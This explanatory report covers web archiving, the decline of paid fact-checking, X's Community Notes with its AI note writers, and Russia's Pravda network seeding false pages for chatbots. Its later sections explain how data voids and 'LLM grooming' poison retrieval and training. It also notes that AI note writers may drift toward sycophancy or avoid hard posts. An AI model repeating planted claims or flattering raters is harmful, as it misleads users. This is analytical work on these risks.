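Anyone trying to recover a deleted government page will probably start with the Wayback Machine, a free collection of more than a trillion saved web pages. It belongs to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that Brewster Kahle founded in San Francisco in 1996. *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive* (Hew-Low, 2026) describes the Archive's headquarters, a former Christian Science church that houses some of its servers.

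### How the Wayback Machine works

A program called a crawler downloads a page and its images, then follows the links on it and downloads those pages too. The Archive stores each copy with the date and time, and anyone can enter a web address and choose which dated copy to view. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* explains that users can also save pages the crawlers haven't reached.

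These snapshots are good evidence of what a page contained, but they can be inaccurate or incomplete. If the Archive has no copy of an image from the same visit, it uses the one nearest in time, so a reader may see Monday's headline beside Thursday's photograph. Crawlers also miss most content behind a login or a search form.

Website owners can keep the Archive out by listing its crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which is only a request, or by setting their servers to refuse the crawlers (a hard block). They can also ask the Archive to exclude their site, and exclusion hides snapshots it has already taken. Anyone who looks up the Des Moines Register in the Archive gets a message that the address "has been excluded", according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

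### Who relies on it

Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later, as had about a quarter of all the pages it sampled from 2013 to 2023. The Internet Archive's *FAQ* cites an analysis by one of its own data scientists, who found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages. The Archive probably does better with pages that people care about, because Pew sampled at random and crawlers find pages by following links. Pew took its sample from the collection of another nonprofit, Common Crawl, which had therefore copied every page in the sample, including those the Wayback Machine missed.

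Wikipedia's verifiability rule is of little use if the sources an article cites have disappeared. A program tests the links in footnotes and replaces dead ones with links to archived snapshots. By October 2018, the program and human editors had repaired more than nine million links.

Journalists use snapshots to check what someone published on a given day. According to beSpacific's *Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, President Trump complained in 2018 that Google's homepage had not promoted his State of the Union speech, and Google proved him wrong with the Archive's copy of the page. US courts also accept snapshots, but usually want an Archive employee to vouch for them. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that a judge had wrongly accepted one without such support.

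### Lawsuits over books and records

The Archive also scans printed books. It used to lend one digital copy for each printed copy that it or a partner library owned. When the pandemic closed libraries in March 2020, the Archive dropped this limit for about 12 weeks. Hachette, HarperCollins, Penguin Random House and Wiley sued that June. A federal judge ruled for the publishers in 2023, and an appeals court agreed in September 2024. Both courts rejected the one-for-one lending as well as the emergency lending. The Archive didn't take the case to the Supreme Court, and it withdrew about 500,000 books from lending.

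Universal, Sony and other record companies sued the Archive in 2023 for digitising old 78-rpm records and putting them online. They eventually listed 4,142 recordings. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each, or $621 million in total, many times the Archive's annual income. The two sides settled in September 2025 on undisclosed terms.

Neither case was about saved web pages. But the same charity owns the books, the records and the Wayback Machine, so a ruinous judgment over music could have closed all three.

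### Keeping the site running

In October 2024 hackers stole data on 31 million user accounts while a flood of traffic knocked the site offline. The stored pages survived, and readers could open them again within days, but they couldn't save new ones until November. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* overstates the outage when it reports that the attack put the Wayback Machine out of action for weeks.

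A less visible failure followed in 2025, when the Archive's snapshots of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October. beSpacific attributes the drop to a "breakdown" in some of the Archive's projects. Nobody can go back and save what those homepages showed on the missing days.

In September 2026 the Archive was struggling with waves of automated traffic, and its defences sometimes blocked real readers. It apologised for this in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026). The Archive relies on donations, grants and fees from libraries. Engadget reports that more than 80 of its 124 eligible US workers have signed up to join a union and want better pay. A fall in donations would make it harder to pay them and to keep the site running.

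### Why news publishers block it

Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) counted 382 news sites that by May 2026 disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Archive, up from 241 in January. Local outlets made up 342 of the 382. Some of the increase came from Nieman Lab adding crawler names to its search and checking more sites.

The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, says some sites are also blocking crawlers it doesn't use. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* repeats a count of 23 major publications that block "ia_archiverbot", which Graham says is not one of its crawlers. The count is therefore better evidence that publishers want to block the Archive than that the Archive has lost access to their sites.

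| Publisher | What it restricts | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Refuses the Archive's crawlers | AI companies could take its articles from the Wayback Machine without permission |
| The Guardian | Keeps articles out of the Archive's API, a channel for automated access, and out of its address search, but leaves homepages and topic pages | AI companies could connect their own systems to the API |
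| Advance Local, owner of The Oregonian's site | Refuses the crawlers | To protect the value of its work from unfair use by others |
| The Baltimore Banner | Refuses the Archive but admits ChatGPT's and Claude's crawlers | Chatbots might cite the Archive's copy instead of the Banner |

Publishers have good reason to worry about scraping, the automated copying of their sites. At the Financial Times, a single account tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from roughly 700,000 internet addresses, according to Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*. Publishers also sell licences to AI companies, and free copies could make those licences less valuable. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) points out that publishers are generally happy for ProQuest and LexisNexis, which charge for access, to keep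 their articles. Publishers therefore seem to object mainly to copies that are free.

In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham called the concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He said the Archive watches for scrapers and limits how fast anyone can download pages. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

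"Unfounded" is still too strong. A reader replied on Techdirt that nobody can stop scraping completely, and quoted Nieman Lab's finding that in January 2026 the Archive's robots.txt file barred no AI crawlers. In 2023 The Washington Post examined C4, a collection of web text used to train language models, and found that the Wayback Machine ranked 187th among the collection's 15 million sites.

Blocking the Archive closes one route to publishers' articles, but scrapers have many others. A media executive told Digiday that they pose as human readers or as Google's crawler, and come in through people's home internet connections. Historians, however, lose a record they can't get elsewhere. EFF's *Blocking the Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) notes that saved pages are often the only reliable evidence of how a story first appeared, since publishers sometimes change or remove articles without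 notice. Techdirt adds that future historians will find many conspiracy sites from 2025 but not The New York Times.

Publishers' own archives are a poor substitute for the Internet Archive. In October 2026 more than 100 old articles disappeared from the feminist site Jezebel, by The Washington Post's count. Some returned, many without their authors' names. *Who Owns a Newsroom's Memory?* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the editor of a sister site thought the two sites had lost at least 1,000 articles. Paste, which owns both sites, disputes parts of the story.

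By late 2026 publishers were looking for broader remedies against scraping. In October The New York Times and The Atlantic joined a coalition that is drafting common standards for AI licences, according to Press Gazette's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. British and American publishers were also lobbying for laws to make bots identify themselves. Such laws would help publishers tell an archive from a disguised scraper, but publishers still wouldn't know who later copies pages from the archive. Graham said in May that the Archive was talking to many publishers about their concerns.

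### Rescuing government data in 2025

Government websites change whenever a new president takes office, so a group of libraries and nonprofits has copied them around each transition since 2008. The Internet Archive is a leading member of the group, called the End of Term Archive. By February 2025, shortly after federal agencies removed pages to comply with President Trump's order on gender, the group had collected more than 500 terabytes, including over 100 million web pages.

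Crawlers are better at saving pages than data, so other groups collected the data directly. Harvard Law School's library copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the government's data catalogue. Data librarians set up the Data Rescue Project, which kept a public list of who had saved what, so that volunteers could work on what no one had saved yet. Another group of volunteers rebuilt the CDC's website from copies made before the removals.

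These copies had limits. Some catalogue entries lead to a search form instead of a file, and a crawler can save the form but not the database behind it. Interactive tools take even more work to preserve. In February 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency took down EJScreen, a map of pollution and population by neighbourhood, and outside researchers had to rebuild it from saved data and code.

A saved copy also lacks anything added after the day it was made. The US weather agency, NOAA, stopped updating its database of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025. Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired the scientist who had run the database and relaunched it that October. The nonprofit could do this because insurers and public agencies still record disaster losses. A volunteer group couldn't continue the census this way, because the group can't require anyone to answer.

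### Libraries that publishers cannot refuse

Many countries have legal deposit laws, which require publishers to give the national library a copy of everything they print. Some have extended these laws to the web. Since 2013 the British Library and five other libraries have had the right to copy UK websites without asking permission. A British newspaper therefore has no right to keep its articles out of the national collection, though it can keep them out of the Wayback Machine.

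In return, readers can see most of these copies only on the libraries' premises. This protects publishers' sales and makes scraping difficult, but it doesn't much help a reader in Singapore who wants to check a quotation. Hackers also attacked the British Library in October 2023, and its web archive stayed offline for more than a year. The library depends on public money, so it may be a less reliable record of things a government would like people to forget.

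The United States has no general legal deposit requirement for websites. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not force Valancourt Books, a small publisher, to hand over free printed copies, because that took its property without payment. That objection may be weaker for web pages, since a crawler leaves the publisher with everything it had.

### Copies that repair one another

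Legal deposit gets around a publisher's refusal, but each library can still lose its copy. Stanford's library developed a system for this problem called LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe". Each member library keeps its own copies of the journals it subscribes to, and the libraries' computers regularly compare them:

1. One computer asks a sample of the others to check a document, and sends them a random number.
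2. Each computer combines the number with its own copy to calculate a short code. Changing even one letter of the document would change the code. The random number stops a computer that has lost its copy from sending an old answer.
3. If nearly all the codes match the first computer's, its copy is probably sound. If nearly all differ, it gets a good copy from the publisher or another library. If the vote is split, it alerts a person.

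The repairs matter as much as the number of copies. Suppose each of seven libraries has a 5% chance of losing a document in any year. If nobody repairs anything, a given copy has only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, and the chance that all seven disappear is

$$(1-0.95^{50})^7\approx 0.57$$

If the libraries replace lost copies every year, the document disappears only if all seven lose it in the same year. The chance of that happening at some point in 50 years is about

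$$50\times 0.05^7\approx 0.00000004$$

or one in 26 million.

These invented numbers apply only if the libraries fail independently. Copies under one owner don't, even in different cities, because a single lawsuit or bankruptcy can affect them all. Seven libraries running the same faulty software might also fail together. LOCKSS is also easier to run for journals than for the whole web, because few libraries could afford to store even one copy of a trillion pages.

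CLOCKSS, a related archive that libraries and academic publishers run together, keeps its copies closed until a work is no longer available from any publisher. Newspapers that fear scraping could accept a similar arrangement, since AI companies can't scrape closed copies. But a reader who suspected a newspaper of quietly rewriting a story couldn't compare it with the original while the new version was still online.

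## Fact-checking: from paid professionals to crowd-written notes

An archived page lets a reader confirm what a politician claimed last year, but someone still has to check whether it was true. Fact-checkers look for evidence and publish a verdict with their sources, so readers can follow the same steps. Starting in 2016, technology companies paid for much of this work and showed the verdicts to their users. Meta and Google reduced their support in 2025, and volunteers and AI systems now write many of the corrections people see on social media.

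### How Meta and Google used fact-checkers

Facebook, now owned by Meta, started paying independent fact-checkers in December 2016, after critics accused it of spreading false stories during the US presidential election. It generally required them to be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit. The IFCN's code requires members to disclose their funding, owners, methods and correction policies, according to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026).

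A fact-checker in Meta's programme chose a suspect post, often from those that users or software had flagged, investigated it, and gave it a rating such as "false" or "missing context". Meta put a label on the post with a link to her article, and showed the post to fewer people if she had rated it false. Its software also looked for copies, so one rating could affect thousands of posts. But Meta's rules barred her from rating political speech, as Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez (2026) note in *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*. The main funder of fact-checking had therefore excluded its original subject, since the practice grew out of journalists' efforts to hold politicians to account.

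Google made fact-checks easier to find. Fact-checkers could list the claim, who had made it and their verdict in an article's code, and Google displayed this summary in its search results.

| Control right | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Edit | Fact-checkers wrote the verdicts, but Meta chose the rating categories and excluded some subjects |
| Delete | Fact-checkers could withdraw an article, and Meta could remove a label or a post |
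| Host | Fact-checkers ran their own websites, Meta ran the labels and Google ran the search summaries |
| Fund | Meta and grant-making bodies paid the most, with smaller sums from TikTok and others |
| Appoint staff | Fact-checkers hired their own staff, and Meta chose which organisations to pay |
| Grant access | Anyone could read the articles, but Meta and Google decided whether their users came across them |
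| Permit copying | Each fact-checker set its own terms |

Meta could therefore shut down most of the system just by ending its payments to fact-checkers and removing the labels, without changing any verdicts.

### Meta and Google pull back

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video on 7 January 2025 that the company would end the programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". About 70% of Republicans in an earlier survey also thought fact-checkers favoured one side. The survey shows distrust, but not whether the fact-checkers deserved it, because people may also distrust someone for correcting their own side. Fact-checkers replied that Meta had always decided what happened to a post.

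The programme continued in other countries, but Poynter (2025) reported that nobody there knew whether or when it would end. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) of the world's fact-checkers found that nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active, took part in the programme early that year.

In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop showing fact-check summaries in its search results, saying they no longer added much for users. It kept a separate tool for searching fact-checks, but people have to suspect a claim before they think to use it. In October Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said it had lost funding from Google that was worth more than £1 million the year before.

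When the IFCN surveyed its members in February 2026, 22.6% called their finances sustainable, 67.2% called themselves vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis. Over a third had cut full-time staff in 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census*, the latest Duke count, that Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

The IFCN reports that Meta's share of fact-checkers' revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, but these averages are doubtful. The Duke Reporters' Lab described the 2024 figure as an average only for organisations in Meta's programme, and the shares in the IFCN's 2025 chart add up to well over 100%. A clearer sign of dependence is that 37.7% of the organisations that answered a question about the programme got more than half their income from it.

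Ryan counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, only about 4% fewer than a year earlier and more than twice as many as in 2016. At the profession's annual conference that year, the IFCN's director appealed to the absent technology companies to "rejoin us", as PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) reports. The surviving organisations are covering less, though. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and the shares for every other topic fell too. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the claims that fact-checkers had no time to check aren't marked.

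### How Community Notes chooses a note

Zuckerberg copied the replacement from X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Volunteers write short notes with sources under posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the public only the notes that pass a test.

At first, a note passed if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A note could do that by pleasing one political side, as long as most of the raters came from it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a better test called bridging-based ranking, which shows a note only when people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. It predicts how user u will rate note n, on a scale where 0 is unhelpful and 1 is helpful:

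$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to approve of notes, and $i_u$ (the rater intercept) is how generous this rater is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ stand for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is the note intercept, $i_n$, which is the approval that the other terms don't explain. In the 2022 version, the public saw a note if its score was at least 0.40.

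The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without being given who is on the left or the right, by looking for values that bring its predictions close to the actual ratings. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors. The program therefore explains as much approval as it can by shared viewpoint, and attributes only the rest to the note itself. In practice the factors match political ideology closely, as Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

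Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (factor −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (factor +1) all rate two notes. The raters are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0, and μ is 0.2.

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Note's factor | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.55 |

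For note A, the predictions are 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which fits the ratings exactly. Its score of 0.3 is below 0.40, so the public never sees it, while note B passes even though fewer people like it. The penalties would lower both scores somewhat without changing this result. A note's score here is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.2, so the 20 people on the right have as much influence as the 80 on the left.

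This is close to what Goldman's formula recommends. Political opponents rarely copy each other's opinions, so their agreement is usually better evidence than agreement among allies. But opponents can share a mistake, and a true note will fail if one side rejects it. The test selects notes that both sides accept, and these are often accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines in which 97% were judged entirely accurate.

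The new test also did better than the old one in surveys that Twitter's own staff ran. In December 2021, people who saw a note selected by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84% test, the difference was 22%. Republicans in particular found the bridging notes more helpful.

### Notes that arrive late or disappear

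*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) tracked reposts of 237,677 posts on X and estimated that showing a note reduced a post's spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that its author would delete it. Other research that Miller and colleagues cite found a 46% fall in reposts. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a later analysis by Chuai's team that found no effect on engagement with misinformation, and another study in which accounts gained followers after receiving a note.

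Delay may explain part of this conflict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note, and Chuai and colleagues warn that notes may miss the stage when posts spread fastest. If, hypothetically, 80% of a post's reposts came before the note, cutting the rest by 62% would reduce the total by only 12%. Meta and X also don't automatically show a post to fewer people once it has a note, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) explains. Meta did do this when a professional rated a post false, so its American users lost that limit on false posts as well as the fact-checkers' judgement.

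Most Community Notes never appear on X. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X displayed 10% of the 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024 and later stopped displaying 30.2% of those, so only about 7% appeared and stayed up. Many of the others were presumably poor or unnecessary, but *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never got enough votes for a verdict, which suggests that nobody properly judged them.

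Notes can also disappear because someone organises votes against them. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on the messaging app Telegram to vote against a note on one of its posts. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code word for methamphetamine. The note disappeared about a day later, though nobody can prove that the subscribers' votes caused this. CJR found at least 20 similar requests from two channels.

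The worked example shows how few votes might be enough to remove a note. Note B stays up as long as the two sides' approval rates average at least 60%. If 14 more right-leaning raters all voted against it, approval on the right would fall from 75% to 44%, and the note would disappear even though 100 people had already rated it. The real system makes this harder by ignoring raters whose votes often differ from the final result. Still, bridging makes it easier for one side to block a note than to publish one alone.

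Community Notes also depends on the profession it was supposed to replace. Miller and colleagues summarise research which found that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. They also cite a comparison in which notes appeared faster than professional checks but tended to build on them for common falsehoods. If more fact-checking organisations close, volunteers will have to do that research themselves or leave the claims unchecked.

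### AI systems that write the notes

Volunteers are already short of time. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes submitted grew by 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore hardly changed.

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI systems that propose notes. The largest system belongs to SpaceXAI, the Musk company that now runs Community Notes. In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. It drafts several notes with two versions of Grok, discards those that its models predict raters will dislike, and deletes notes that start to do badly. Human raters still decide which notes appear. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30%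 had notes only from people.

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher on average, though the gap was smallest on the right. But X displayed 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes had been posted earlier and had collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

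These results show that raters like AI notes, but only indirectly that the notes are accurate. An AI that learns from approval can become sycophantic, as chatbots do. Having to please people on opposing political sides should limit this, since flattering one side would alienate the other. But X also lets more successful AI writers submit more notes. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may submit 500. The easiest way to earn the larger quota may be to avoid the divisive posts where a correction is most likely to fail.

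Musk's company now hosts the notes, writes the code that selects them and runs Grok, the AI that drafts half of the notes shown. The company publishes its code and data, so outsiders can recalculate every score, and Grok has to follow the same rules as anyone else's AI writer. If somebody slanted Grok's instructions again, as happened in February 2025, the slanted notes would still need approval from both sides. Notes that Grok never wrote would be harder to spot, because nobody votes on them.

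### The claim that Covid-19 was man-made

Facebook made a serious mistake about Covid-19 by treating an open question as settled. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, it said it would remove posts claiming that the virus was man-made. On 26 May, it said it would stop removing them, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Earlier that day, President Biden had told US intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days.

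No decisive evidence had appeared in those three and a half months, but more scientists were openly saying the question was unresolved. In a letter to the journal *Science* that May, 18 of them called both an accidental laboratory leak and natural spread from animals viable explanations. People often confused the idea of a leak with the idea that the virus was man-made, but laboratories also keep natural viruses, which can leak too. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a leak without more data from China.

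Facebook may therefore have been right that the virus was not man-made. But it was wrong to treat "scientists have found no good evidence for this" as "this is false" and enforce that on all its users. Like any mistaken source that many people rely on, it pushed them all the same way at once. Removing the posts also removed the arguments that might have revealed the error. A label saying that most virologists doubted the claim would have kept those arguments visible and been easier to change.

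PolitiFact handled its own error better in some respects. In September 2020 it gave its harshest rating to a virologist's claim that the virus was man-made. In May 2021 it withdrew the rating, explained that experts now disputed a statement it had relied on, and kept an archived copy of the article that readers could still see.

A useful correction has to reach the people who saw the original. X took a step towards this in 2023, when it began notifying users if a note later appeared on a post they had liked, reposted or replied to. When a source changes a verdict, it should keep the old one beside the new one, state what evidence led to the change, and restore anything it wrongly took down. Someone other than the original judge should hear complaints, but in Meta's programme a publisher who disputed a rating had to appeal to the fact-checker who had given it.

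A written policy doesn't guarantee any of this. Stremlau and colleagues describe a study of corrections by members of a European fact-checking network, which found that practice depended more on each organisation's culture than on shared rules. The bodies that set the standards did not systematically check compliance. Community Notes, by contrast, recalculates scores as ratings come in and can drop a bad note quickly, but when a note vanishes, readers can't tell whether it was wrong or its opponents voted it down.

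### Governments that imitate fact-checkers

Some governments have copied fact-checkers' methods but not their independence. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes several Russian examples. War on Fakes, a project with ties to the Russian state, uses the language of fact-checking to endorse claims that suit the government and dismiss the rest as manipulation. During the pandemic, the state-sponsored Coronafake asked the public to send in news reports that contradicted official accounts, including casualty figures. Lapsha.Media invites users to submit their own analyses of supposed fakes.

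Volunteers for Coronafake helped the state find people who contradicted it, whereas Community Notes volunteers can publish a note disputing the platform's owner if enough raters on both sides agree. Asmolov admits that outsiders can't easily measure how many people take part in projects like Coronafake.

Russia has also set up a rival to the IFCN, the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which the state news agency TASS helped to found. TASS's director general, Andrey Kondrashov, told a Russian-Chinese media forum that the network uses AI to identify false information and its sources. Asmolov reads this as a statement of intent, not proof that the system works. He expects governments to build national AI models into such networks, so that an official verdict could look like a machine's neutral answer. Journalists who tested the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT found that both already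 censored questions about the war in Ukraine.

A state-aligned fact-check can mislead without containing a false statement. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime correctly pointed out that images of protests had been altered with AI, and presented this as evidence that foreigners had staged the protests. But people can alter images of real protests, so the edits didn't show that these were staged.

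Asmolov proposes that AI stop giving verdicts on contested events and instead present several perspectives, with the assumptions behind each. A government would find it harder to turn such a tool into an official judge of truth. Presenting several perspectives may help when people disagree about what an event means, but when they disagree about whether it happened, giving every account a fair hearing helps people who invent false ones. Asmolov says he does not regard all claims as equally valid, but he doesn't explain how the AI would decide which ones to leave out. The dialogues in which GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories worked by responding to the evidence people gave for their beliefs, so it seems unwise to give up verdicts where the evidence is good.

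Readers can often tell an independent fact-checker from an imitation by its record. An independent one should sometimes rule against its own government and its funders, and readers can look for such rulings without knowing the subject. By this test, Meta's American partners were a mixed case. They could publish whatever they liked about politicians on their own websites, but Meta, which paid many of them, wouldn't let them rate politicians' own words on Facebook.

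## False pages planted for AI systems to read

A government that wants to influence what chatbots tell people can publish false pages and wait for AI systems to find them, without setting up a fact-checking network. Anyone else with a website can do the same. The pages need no reputation and hardly any human readers.

### Two routes into an answer

Web text reaches an AI system's answers through training and through retrieval. In training, a model learns from a vast amount of text and may repeat a claim that appears often enough. This route is slow because a new page has no effect until a company trains a model on it. Even then, a single page has very little effect.

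In retrieval, the system searches the web while answering. It turns the user's question into search terms, gets back a ranked list of pages and summarises passages from a few of them, usually with links. A new page can change answers within hours of being published.

Influencing models through their training data seems to work for governments that control most of the press in their language. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A group of obscure websites supplies a much smaller share of a language's text, so it probably has less influence on training.

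### Data voids

Retrieval is easier to exploit, at least on subjects that few reliable sources cover. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the name "data void" to search terms for which the relevant information is scarce, missing or deeply flawed.

Suppose a chatbot reads the top ten search results for every question. If it looks up the US unemployment rate, any false pages have to compete with thousands of newspaper articles and the Bureau of Labor Statistics website. But if it looks up a bribe that somebody invented last week, all ten pages may be copies of the invention, because honest reporters have had no reason to deny it yet. Under Goldman's formula, the nine extra copies add no evidence, but a chatbot that mistakes them for separate reports may present the bribe as well established.

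### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant false pages for AI systems to read is the Pravda network, a group of Russia-aligned websites named after the Russian word for "truth". NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that the network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages and often under names that suggest a local news site.

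The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million for 2025. Yet the network's main English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The nonprofit inferred that the sites were probably meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) warns that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid per article might also produce millions of pages that nobody reads.

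Some of the pages are cited on Wikipedia, a more reliable source that AI companies train on and chatbots often retrieve. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. The count doesn't show how many of these links supported a false claim.

### Why two audits disagreed

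NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots a few weeks later and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
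|---|---|---|
| Answers | 450, from 10 chatbots | 416, from 4 chatbots |
| Questions | A third neutral, a third assuming the claim was true, a third trying to produce misinformation | All neutral, asking for a yes or no |
| Repeating a claim with a warning | Counts as misinformation | Counts only if the chatbot confirmed the claim |
| False answers | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

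The largest difference is in the questions. Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, obtained an unpublished NewsGuard figure of about 16% for wrong answers to neutral or leading questions. Their wording doesn't make clear whether that is 16% of those answers or of all 450. Depending on which is meant, the remaining false answers imply that chatbots went along with the hostile prompts between 53% and 69% of the time. Those prompts show how far a chatbot will help a propagandist, which matters, but they don't show what it tells someone who is curious.

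Leading questions also affect how chatbots respond. NewsGuard asked why President Zelensky of Ukraine had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real. The network had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no citations of Pravda sites in the chatbots' replies.

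Timing may explain some of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its findings, so by then the chatbots could have found articles debunking the claims. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally tried two of NewsGuard's questions that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

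The two audits agree much more closely on how often chatbots linked to the network's pages. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers with these links, all to questions about obscure claims and none to questions about well-known ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They concluded that data voids explain the links better than grooming does. Their evidence is good on where the links appear but weaker on why. A network that republishes everything will fill some voids whether or not its operators intend it to, and a model that absorbed a falsehood in training can repeat it without linking to anything.

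NewsGuard and its critics have both overstated their case somewhat. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but its audit found chatbots citing 92 of them. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation together with claims they repeated, but NewsGuard's published rules count a claim as debunked if the chatbot classifies it as misinformation. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so blocking the Pravda network would have left most of the errors.

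### Audits since then

Chatbots soon did better on the network's claims. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported that in a May 2025 retest they repeated a false claim or failed to respond 24% of the time, down from 52% in the first audit.

NPR and NewsGuard ran a broader test in July 2026. They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either the chatbots or the ordinary results, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time.

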